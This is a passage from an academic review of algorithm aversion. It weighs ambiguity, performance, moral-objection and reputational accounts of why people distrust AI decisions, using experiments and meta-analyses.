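A rival explanation is that people avoid an AI system because they underrate its accuracy, overrate their own, or mind a machine's errors more than a person's. The unknown decision process plays no role in this explanation.

### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

The best-known support for this view comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They read test scores, work experience and other facts about real former students, and forecast how well each had done as a percentile of the class. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts. All participants read that thoughtful analysts had built the model from the records of hundreds of past students.

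One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38.

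People tended to trust the model until they saw it make forecasts. The group that had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.70. The two groups that had watched the model rated their confidence in it at only 2.49 and 2.63, about the same as their confidence in themselves, and were much less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not reduce people's confidence in themselves in the same way.

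Two further experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, switched the task to ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but people who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, so pride in one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw a human and the model forecast side by side were among those least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

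The drop was not always large. In Dietvorst and colleagues' bigger airline experiment, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen its forecasts, and 55% did if they had. Later work still supports the general pattern. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, describe two studies in which bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more sharply than their reliance on a human adviser. They also list several in which people relied more on an algorithm after seeing it give accurate advice.

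### More information, less trust

These results are hard to reconcile with the ambiguity account. People who saw fifteen of the model's forecasts with feedback learned a good deal about how often it was right, which reduced accuracy ambiguity. Every group had read the same description of the process. If people had been avoiding the model because they knew too little about it, those who had watched it should have bet on it at least as often as the others.

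Much of the drop looks like ordinary learning. After the betting, participants estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth, and the average earnings show how often each did.

| What the group had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
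| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People had greatly overestimated how well the model would perform, and watching it made their estimates more accurate. Those who watched only the model still overestimated themselves. Given these estimates, betting on themselves was the sensible choice, and neither ambiguity aversion nor a dislike of machines is needed to explain it.

The group that saw both forecasters is harder to explain this way. On average, they still thought the model was more accurate, by 37% to 32%, but they were reluctant to bet on it. Across all the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Ambiguity aversion produces this kind of gap between what people estimate and what they do, so a defender of the ambiguity account can cite this part of the result. At the least, it suggests that beliefs about accuracy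 do not fully explain the distrust.

The defender can also argue that an unexpected error makes a process seem less understood. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes how people commonly expect automated systems to be perfect and so treat any error as a basic flaw in the system, but tend to blame a person's error on the circumstances. The admissions model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average. Someone who had expected it to be precise may have concluded that they had no idea what it was doing, even though they could recall what had misled them when their own predictions were wrong. On this reading, seeing the model's errors increased process ambiguity while reducing accuracy ambiguity.

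This is plausible, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask people how well they understood the model, so their data cannot confirm it. Without such a measure, the reply is also hard to test, because the ambiguity account can fit a fall in trust as easily as a rise. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller or the human's gets larger. We would expect this if people are judging performance, although a smaller error is also less surprising. A better test would be to explain some of the model's errors and leave others unexplained. If the defender is right, the explained errors should reduce trust less.

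### Preferring a forecaster who might be exactly right

People may also know how accurate a system is but value that accuracy in an unusual way. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the same increase in error bothers them more when it spoils a perfect forecast than when it makes a bad forecast worse. They report nine studies with 4,820 participants in support.

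Suppose a bakery wants to forecast how many loaves it will sell each day. A program is always wrong by 4 loaves. An experienced baker is exactly right on half of all days and wrong by 9 on the others, an average error of 4.5, so the program is more accurate. Which one people prefer depends on how their displeasure grows with the error. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, writes the penalty for an error *e* as *e* to the power α. When α is below 1, people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra loaf of error adds less displeasure than the one before.

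| How displeasure grows | Program | Baker | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of the error (α = 2) | 16 | 40.5 | Program |
| In proportion to the error (α = 1) | 4 | 4.5 | Program |
| With its square root (α = 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | Baker |

With the square root, the program's error of 4 counts as 2 every day. The baker's error of 9 counts as 3, but only on half of the days, so it averages 1.5. Anyone with α below about 0.85 will prefer the baker, even if they know all these numbers.

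The effect should be strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. Even the best possible algorithm is rarely close to perfect on such tasks, and people hardly notice its advantage when, for example, it is wrong by 10 and a person would be wrong by 12. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes how Dietvorst and Bharti gave participants tasks with different amounts of built-in uncertainty and an algorithm that always used the best strategy. The more uncertain the task, the more often people chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

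Dietvorst's 2025 experiments isolate this preference more cleanly. In one, 501 people learned to predict the output of a "number machine" that combined three numbers and then randomly added or subtracted 1. Over 20 practice rounds, they also saw a statistical model's predictions. For half the participants, the model ignored the random step and was always wrong by 1. For the other half, it guessed the random step, so it was exactly right half the time and wrong by 2 otherwise. Both versions earned 90 cents on average in the paid round. People chose the steady model over their own predictions 36% of the time, and the variable one 51% of the time. The two versions had the same average accuracy, pay and description, so neither kind of ambiguity explains the 15-point difference.

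This is a preference for variance, the opposite of simple caution. In the alpha-maxmin model, a cautious overseer gives extra weight to the worst a system might do, but these participants gave extra weight to the best. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that algorithms are consistent, while humans are a little worse on average "but they could do anything". If that is why people choose humans, they are drawn to unpredictability.

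Variance with known odds is risk, and a person can enjoy risk but dislike ambiguity. Even so, the accuracy account is hard to combine with the ambiguity account. If people count only near-perfect answers as wins, wins are rare in uncertain fields, and people tend to seek ambiguity when a win is unlikely. An unknown decision process should then make an algorithm more attractive.

This taste for perfect answers can't explain all of the distrust. Even with the variable model, almost half of the participants bet on themselves, although only 2% had beaten their model in practice. People also don't always put perfect answers first, since 92% preferred a model that was always wrong by 1 to one that was perfect in two of ten rounds and wrong by 4 or 8 in the rest. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in the number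 of errors people would accept from algorithms, and no link between that number and their appetite for risk. The taste for perfect answers also doesn't explain the 2015 results. Participants in the larger airline experiment who had seen both forecasters expected the model to rank about 16 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 9, so a wish for perfect answers should have led them to choose the model.

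It also requires errors that vary in size. A biopsy either finds cancer or doesn't, and a student in the German card game won either €4 or nothing. When errors can have only one size, α makes no difference, and people should always choose the more accurate source.

### When overriding hides the answer

Participants in the laboratory saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, but overseers in real jobs often don't. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how this can keep an overseer from trusting a better machine, even without any bias against machines. In the model, a doctor hears a machine's recommendation and then decides whether to order a biopsy. The doctor holds some probability that the machine is better than they are and revises it as evidence comes in, but only biopsies provide that evidence. If the machine recommends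 a biopsy and the doctor overrides it, nobody learns who was right.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, one patient in ten has cancer. A doctor detects 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A machine could be better, detecting 90% of cancers with false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, or worse, detecting 70% with false alarms for 30%. Suppose the machine is the better kind, and the doctor starts by following it.

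The machine sends 180 of 1,000 patients for a biopsy, 90 with cancer and 90 without. Each cancer found multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. With one false alarm for every cancer found, the doctor soon stops trusting the machine. It also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but they had no biopsy, so the doctor never counts them in its favor.

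The doctor now returns to their own judgement and orders biopsies for 80 patients with cancer and 180 without. The biopsies show whether the machine was right about each of these patients, and if the doctor and the machine make their mistakes independently, it was right about 234 of the 260. The doctor's trust recovers, they follow the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the machine is better than the doctor, the doctor's belief in it swings back and forth forever if the condition is rare enough, which in this example means fewer than about one patient in three. If the condition is more common, the doctor learns that the machine is better. However, when a condition is common, an overseer can also become convinced that a machine is better than they are when it is actually worse.

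This doctor always faces ambiguity about the machine's accuracy, but does not dislike it and acts on their current best guess. Their one mistake is to ignore the cases they could not check. The better machine would recommend a biopsy for 18% of patients and the worse one for 34%, so the doctor could tell which kind they had by counting its recommendations.

However, the model doesn't fully explain algorithm aversion, because nothing in it depends on the adviser being a machine. A doctor supervising a junior colleague with the same error rates would go through the same cycle. The model explains why people override good advice for years, but not why they would accept that advice from a person and refuse it from an AI system. It could explain that difference only if people trust machines less at the start or can check them less often.

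People can also keep overriding an algorithm when they get feedback. Gill and colleagues had participants play rock-paper-scissors with advice from a learning algorithm, and showed them after every round what would have happened if they had chosen the other way. Reliance rose when the early advice was good and fell when it was bad. But people who rejected the advice in one round consistently tended to reject it in the next, even though they could see what they had missed.

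### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

If people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, they should expect less from a machine than from a person with the same record of successes and failures. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this online with 900 people and analysed the responses of 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided whether to count on the ninth being a success. One group read that the sequences were stock-market predictions by an AI model such as ChatGPT, another that they were a person's predictions, and a third that they came from dice rolled against a hidden threshold.

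Comparing records that are identical except that successes and failures are swapped shows how much people learn from a record. Participants counted on another success more often when most past outcomes were successes than when most were failures, by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The difference between the human and the AI was small, and it was significant in a regression that used every decision but not in a simple comparison. After a run of successes late in the record, participants also tended to expect a failure from the dice. They showed hardly any such tendency for the AI or the human, and the two did not differ in this respect.

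The results do not support the idea that people are harder on machines than on humans. When the source had mostly failed, participants were slightly less willing to rely on the human than on the AI. Herold and colleagues also arranged the correct answers so that some participants did well on their own 24 guesses and others did badly. They told participants how many they had got right, then let them choose an AI or a human source for one more round. Among people who had been judging human predictions, 75% switched to the AI after good results and 88% after bad ones. Among those who had been judging the AI's predictions, 65% stayed with it after good results and 47% after bad ones. The effect of the feedback did not differ significantly between the two groups.

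Differences between the studies may explain why errors reduced trust in the model more in 2015. The admissions officers saw forecasts that missed by 20 or 30 percentiles, whereas Herold's participants saw only the words "success" and "failure". Herold's participants were also not comparing the AI with their own judgement. And people who had used chatbots by 2025 may no longer have expected a machine to be perfect, so its failures would have disappointed them less.

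### What this view predicts

If distrust comes from how people judge performance, showing them how accurate the AI is and how well they decide themselves should reduce it. People who think a machine analyst is less accurate than a human one should change their minds when they see both records, and managers who overrate their own judgement should delegate more once they see their own results.

However, telling people how accurate a model is should help only if they also learn how accurate they are themselves. Participants in the first 2015 experiment thought the model would come within five percentiles almost half the time. The true figure of 18% would have disappointed them, but their own was only 14%. Even this comparison may not help if people measure the system against a target instead of against themselves. According to Chicago Booth, participants in another of Dietvorst's studies learned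 that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, and they kept to human forecasts although they believed the algorithm would do better. An overseer who sees outcomes only after acting needs a different kind of information. For example, a hospital could follow up a random sample of the patients whom doctors sent home against the machine's advice.

The German card game is a problem for this view as well as for the ambiguity account, because the students knew the odds for both options and had no reason to misjudge either. Some students who chose the experts may have felt that a machine that fails three times in ten is not good enough, but they would then have been holding the experts to a lower standard.

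If people judge AI systems only by performance, disclosing how a system works should affect their trust only by changing how accurate they think it is. Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary how much participants knew about the model's workings, but they suggested that transparency could make people more comfortable with an algorithm or make it obvious that the algorithm will err. The second possibility offers a way to test the two accounts. Suppose a clear and true explanation shows people that a system uses a cruder method than they had imagined, so they understand it better but expect less of it. Under the ambiguity account, they should rely on it more than their lower estimate of its accuracy alone would suggest, while under the performance account, their reliance should fall exactly in line with that estimate.

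## The case that people object to a machine deciding

People may distrust AI decisions partly because they object to a machine deciding. That distrust would remain even if they knew exactly how the system works and how often it is right. A defendant could read every line of a sentencing program, accept that it makes fewer mistakes than judges, and still want a judge. By contrast, if people distrust AI decisions because they don't know how the system works or misjudge its accuracy, enough of the right information should remove their distrust.

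### A decider who can set the rule aside

Two laboratory studies with students at a technical university, both from early 2020, tested whether people want a decider who is free to depart from a rule. In the first, 60 students acted as workers and earned 10 cents for each slider they dragged to the middle of a screen. They worked in pairs, and the computer doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen partner, so partners could disagree about how to split the total. Before the work began, another 30 students, acting as deciders, each picked one of six rules for splitting the money, based on ideas such as equal shares, merit or winner takes all. The computer then randomly drew one of these picks.

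The workers did not know which rule the computer had drawn, but they could choose whether an algorithm or a human decider would apply it. The algorithm would apply it automatically, while the human would first see what each partner had earned and could then keep the rule or switch to another at no cost. Workers paid 10 cents to choose, and those with no preference could keep the money. In the second study, 58 new workers had the same choice, except that the human decider would lose a €10 payment by changing the rule.

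| Human decider on offer | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change the rule | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Loses €10 by changing the rule | 14% | 19% | 67% |

Three times as many workers chose a human who was free to depart from the rule as chose the algorithm, but this preference disappeared in the second study, where the human had a strong reason to stick to the rule. These workers therefore wanted a decider who could make an exception, and had no general objection to a machine. However, only 19 workers in the second study stated a preference, so it could have missed a modest preference for humans.

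The first result is a problem for the ambiguity account because the algorithm had the better specified process. Workers knew it would apply the drawn rule whatever happened. The human started from the same unknown rule but might replace it for reasons the workers could not know in advance. People who dislike an unknown decision process should have chosen the algorithm, but most of those who stated a preference chose the human.

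The best reply is that discretion can make the outcome feel less uncertain. The drawn rule might be harsh, and workers who imagine a decent person in charge may expect that person to correct the worst results. Suppose the algorithm could leave a worker with anything from €0 to €4, while the worker expects a human to keep the amount between €1 and €3. Both ranges have a midpoint of €2, so someone neutral towards ambiguity has no reason to prefer either. Someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on the worst case and 0.3 on the best values the algorithm at €1.20 and the human at €1.60. This reply also fits the second study, because few deciders would give up €10 to correct an unfair split.

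This reply does require workers to have been optimistic about the deciders. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who were free to change the rule did so, and all four went back to the rule they had picked at the start, before anyone had earned anything. Workers may have expected mercy anyway, as people tend to assume that others would decide as they would. Telling workers which rule the computer had drawn would test the reply. If they knew that the algorithm would split the money equally and still paid for a human who was free to change the rule, uncertainty about the algorithm could not explain their choice. A fuller description of the algorithm would only confirm that it never makes exceptions.

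Discretion also leaves room for prejudice, which could explain why workers elsewhere have preferred a gender-blind algorithm.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

Patients may worry that a machine will ignore whatever is unusual about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry uniqueness neglect. In one experiment, participants resisted AI when considering care for themselves but not when considering care for someone else, although they had read that the human and the AI were equally accurate. They knew no more about how the AI worked when the patient was someone else, so an unknown process cannot explain the difference by itself.

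A supporter of the ambiguity account could say that uniqueness neglect is a kind of ambiguity, because people who think they are unusual may doubt that an average accuracy figure applies to them. However, these patients seem to expect the machine to do worse for them, which is pessimism about its accuracy. Resistance also disappeared in another experiment when the AI's care was presented as personalised. Patients learned very little about the process from that description, except that it takes account of their differences. A detailed, honest explanation of a system that treats everyone alike should increase the worry.

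Despite this worry, people preferred an AI provider to a human one once they knew the AI was better, though less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better*, reanalysed three of the experiments, which covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference on a scale from 1 (the human) to 7 (the AI), with 4 meaning indifference. The average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the AI performed slightly better than the human, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it performed much better.

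Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their view, being a machine is a drawback that better performance or a lower price can outweigh. They pointed to an experiment in which people chose among providers that differed in price, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and whether they were human. Whether the provider was human mattered most, closely followed by accuracy. Being a robot lowered a provider's appeal by 30 points on average, but people varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52. If these values roughly follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the robot.

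### Decisions that seem to need a mind

People may also believe that only someone who can think and feel should make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray tested this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* with a story about Jason, a child with a spinal injury that will probably leave him paralysed. Surgery could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Some respondents read that a doctor decided to operate, and others read that a computer system called HealthComp did. The surgery succeeded in both versions.

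Respondents then rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make this decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71, although both had made the same choice with the same good result. Respondents also rated the computer much less able to think and plan (2.51, against 4.36 for the doctor) and to feel (1.26, against 4.03). When Bigman and Gray controlled for these ratings, the difference in acceptability was no longer significant. Only the ratings for thinking and planning contributed significantly here, whereas in their experiments on drone strikes the ratings for feeling did too.

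Knowing HealthComp's accuracy reduced respondents' aversion but did not eliminate it. When respondents read that HealthComp and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose HealthComp to make the decision. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp and 28% chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high.

None of these respondents knew how HealthComp reaches its decisions, so the ambiguity account could also explain their reluctance. Perhaps people who rate a machine low on thinking and feeling are partly reporting that they can't imagine how it decides. Bigman and Gray did not measure felt understanding, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. But they did find that people are less willing to let a human make a moral decision when that human seems to have less of a mind. The average rating for letting an army officer decide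 on a drone strike was 3.24 when the story described him as having a high capacity for feeling, and 2.76 when it described a low one.

Giving a machine apparent feelings did little to make its decision more acceptable. In one experiment, respondents thought HealthComp slightly more able to feel when it spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions than when it had a flat voice (1.95 compared with 1.14), but they did not find its decision significantly more acceptable (2.43 compared with 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may unsettle people, cancelling out any benefit. This is possible, but it leaves the evidence about minds in machines mainly correlational. That evidence also concerns what people find acceptable in stories about others, which may differ from what they would accept for themselves.

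### Someone to hold responsible

Someone harmed by a doctor or a manager can demand an explanation, complain or sue. If people prefer human deciders because humans can take the blame, they should want one even when that person only applies a fixed rule. The second slider study let 58 workers pay for such a person, and only 8 did. But the workers were splitting a few euros, so they had little to blame anyone for. People also tend to mind a loss more when a person causes it than when chance does, which is called betrayal aversion and would weaken a preference for a responsible human.

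*Blame the Machine* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether managers use algorithms to avoid blame. In the experiment, 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany imagined being an executive who had to predict how well employees would perform. Half were told that the predictions would decide promotions, and the rest that they would decide dismissals. They could make the predictions themselves or hand the task to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were. People who want to avoid blame should hand over dismissals more often than promotions. The algorithm was chosen by 25% of the dismissal group and 21% of the promotion group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employees might still want a person to blame even if managers don't use machines to escape blame, but this experiment did not test that.

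### Why grave decisions make people more reluctant

In the German card game, students avoided the algorithm more often when the imagined decision was serious. Each student rated the seriousness of the decision from 0 to 10 before choosing.

| Service | Average gravity rating | Share choosing the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
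| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

Each extra point of gravity lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.3. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would consider a serious decision more carefully and so notice that the algorithm had better odds. The size of the effect is uncertain given the wide interval, and each service had only 22 to 25 students.

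Beliefs about accuracy can't easily explain this pattern, because the odds and the prize were the same in every scenario. A supporter of the performance account could say that people hold machines to higher standards when lives are at stake, but this describes the finding without explaining it.

The ambiguity account doesn't predict the pattern either. The students knew the odds, and even if they hadn't, the seriousness of the decision wouldn't matter in the alpha-maxmin model. Making everything at stake ten times as important multiplies the value of following the human and the value of following the machine by ten, so the same option is still better. The account needs an extra assumption, for example that the workings of a medical AI seem more mysterious than those of a weather program, or that people dislike ambiguity more when the consequences are serious.

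An objection to machines making moral decisions is a better explanation, because the three most serious services involve people's lives or liberty. Concern for the imaginary patients and passengers alone would have favoured the algorithm, which had the higher success rate, so the students must also have cared who provided the service. Uniqueness neglect is less convincing, because only a quarter of the students avoided the algorithm for dating, even though a good match depends on personal quirks at least as much as safe driving does.

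### Overriding good advice to look skilled

An employee who has no objection to machines, and who understands and trusts a system completely, may still override it because following it would look bad. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even if everyone is rational.

In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. In Weitzner's numerical example, half of all workers are highly skilled and are right 62% of the time on their own. The rest are right 55% of the time, and an algorithm is right 60%. The worker and the manager both see the algorithm's prediction, but only the worker knows their skill and hunch. Once the outcome is known, the manager revises the probability that the worker is highly skilled. The worker wants this probability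 to be as high as possible because future pay depends on it.

The firm would do best if highly skilled workers followed their own hunches and the others followed the algorithm. Predictions would then be right 61% of the time. But if everyone behaved this way, only highly skilled workers would ever disagree with the algorithm, and the manager would treat any disagreement as proof of skill. Agreeing with the algorithm would look much worse. Even when the shared prediction came true, the manager would put the probability that the worker is highly skilled at only

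0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 1) = 38%,

because every less skilled worker would have agreed with the algorithm too. Less skilled workers would therefore gain by disagreeing, and the efficient arrangement would collapse.

Less skilled workers instead override the algorithm so often that overriding it no longer proves skill. In the example, when their hunch differs from the algorithm's prediction, they follow the algorithm only 1.5% of the time. As a result, the workers' predictions are right 58.5% of the time on average, which is less than the algorithm would achieve alone and almost exactly what the workers would achieve without it.

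These workers know how accurate the algorithm is and have no aversion to ambiguity or to machines. Explaining how it works would change nothing, since they already believe it is better than they are. Making it more accurate would help, because a worker who overrides a better algorithm is more likely to be wrong and lose standing.

In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers could earn a contract extension if an evaluator gave them good feedback. They followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance fell as a result, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same help. The drop is hard to attribute to an unknown decision process, because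 letting the evaluator watch did not make the AI any harder to understand.

In an online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded AI advice because they worried about how they might look, even when other people's opinions could not affect their pay (*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*). That worry seems justified, since research at Duke University found that people see colleagues who use AI at work as less competent and less motivated (Shein, 2025, *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*). The research consisted of four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

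Reputation can't explain every case of algorithm aversion. Patients who choose a doctor over an AI system for their own care have no manager to impress, and Weitzner notes that some investors are reluctant to follow automated financial advice even though following it wouldn't obviously hurt their reputation. The model also applies to any forecast that both the worker and the manager can see, including one by an outside consultant, so it can explain why people rely less on AI than on humans only if we also assume that following an AI looks worse than following a person. An experiment could test this assumption by letting an evaluator see how much some workers rely on an AI and how much others rely on a colleague with the same record.

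Weitzner considers showing the algorithm's prediction only to the worker, so that the manager can't tell when the worker has followed it. Workers in Almog's study followed the AI more when the evaluator couldn't see whether they had. But the people who maintain an algorithm usually need to see its output, and a firm that hides it from managers loses one way to identify skilled workers. Fixed long-term pay would also remove the motive to override good advice, though it might attract mainly less skilled workers.

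## The case that there is little general distrust to explain

Some researchers doubt that people generally distrust AI decisions. They think that whether people avoid or prefer AI decisions depends on the task and on how the experiment is run. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for the cause of "distrust of AI", because there is no single phenomenon to explain.

### Preferring advice because it comes from an algorithm

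In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested how people respond to the same advice when told it came from people or from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the actual weight. Half of the 202 read that it came from earlier participants and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. Two further experiments used the same method with other tasks.

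| Task | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would like another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The song forecasts are the hardest to reconcile with the ambiguity account. One group read that the advice combined the forecasts of 275 participants, while the other read only that it came from an algorithm. The algorithm's unexplained advice had more influence.

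Logg and colleagues described the third experiment to 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list for researchers on judgement and decision making, and offered prizes for accurate predictions. On average, the academics wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. In a task borrowed from Dietvorst and colleagues' airline experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. They chose the algorithm 88% of the time over another participant's estimate, but only 66% of the time over their own. Much of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence, which would also lead people to ignore human advice.

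The preference disappeared among 70 American national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either source when they made forecasts. Members of the public who received the algorithm's advice made more accurate final forecasts than the professionals who received it.

These experiments have two important limits. Participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and seeing one often reduces trust. The human advisers were also ordinary people, not doctors or analysts, so the results can't show how people choose between an algorithm and an expert.

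People can also prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. People would be most accurate if they moved about halfway towards a single stranger's guess and almost all the way towards an average of 314 guesses. They moved 24% of the way towards the stranger's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they fell short by about 26 and 66 percentage points respectively.

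### Economists against chatbots

Antoniou found neither aversion nor appreciation in an experiment designed to separate two causes of a preference for humans. One cause is a belief that humans are more able, and the other is a plain dislike of choosing the machine. In Antoniou's model, the preference for the human source is

*w* × (believed human ability − believed machine ability) + (dislike of machine − dislike of human).

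The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how much people rely on prior beliefs because they can't judge the answer itself. Suppose someone expects economists' answers to be 10 quality points better than a chatbot's and, as a matter of taste, dislikes accepting a chatbot's answer as much as losing 2 points. If the answer is hard to check and *w* is 0.5, the preference for the economist is 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 points. If the answer is easy to check and *w* is 0.1, it is 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3 points. Making answers easier to check therefore separates beliefs from taste, because only the part of the preference that comes from beliefs shrinks.

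This model assumes that people are equally uncertain about both sources and does not treat ambiguity separately. If people were cautious because the machine's odds were unclear, their caution would shrink as answers became easier to check, so it would look like a belief. A dislike of unexplained methods would look like a taste, because it would remain even when answers were easy to check.

In March 2025, 349 people in the United Kingdom each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, earning £0.50 each time they were right. Some had questions with clear mathematical answers, and others had questions that called for more judgement. Some read that the answers came from academic economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest read nothing about the source. The answers to each question were the same regardless of what people read about the source.

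Antoniou scored each person by the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. The label made no significant difference to this score for either the judgement questions (p = 0.418) or the mathematical ones (p = 0.746). The effects of beliefs and tastes could have cancelled out, but this would have had to happen for both kinds of question, even though beliefs should matter less for the mathematical ones.

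The result is weaker evidence of no difference than it sounds. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou used a formal test to show that the two labels were equivalent, but the test counted any difference below 1.5 points as negligible. Changing one verdict moves the score by 2 points, so the labels could pass as equivalent even if the rates at which people accepted the answers differed by up to 15 percentage points. People could also read each answer and judge it for themselves, which patients usually can't do with a diagnosis.

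### Hundreds of comparisons

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a small average preference for humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 comparisons involving 76,142 people and found an average Cohen's *d* of −0.21. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a negative value here means that people responded less favourably to AI. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people dealing with a human would respond more favourably than the average person dealing with AI.

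*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found an average of −0.15 in 287 comparisons. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.127 (a *d* of about −0.26) in 943 comparisons of customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) also found a less favourable response to AI on average.

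Antoniou's experiment could easily have missed an effect this small. With about 68 people under each label, it had less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.21.

Results vary widely around the averages. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the data supplement to Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, the true effect in a new comparison could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. On those figures, about one in three new comparisons should favour AI.

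| Type of comparison | Number of comparisons | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| AI against a non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| AI described as less accurate | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI described as equally accurate | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI described as more accurate | 35 | −0.11 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| Published 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 |
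| Published from 2020 | 300 | −0.12 |

These figures help reconcile the conflicting experiments. Participants generally prefer humans in studies with experts, such as doctors, but not in studies with non-experts. Logg's participants preferred an algorithm to ordinary people.

They also show that there is some distrust left to explain. In 275 of the 440 comparisons, participants weren't told how the AI's accuracy compared with the human's, so a preference for the human may have been a reasonable guess about who was better. But participants also showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they preferred the human by about as much as in the full set even when they were told that both were equally accurate.

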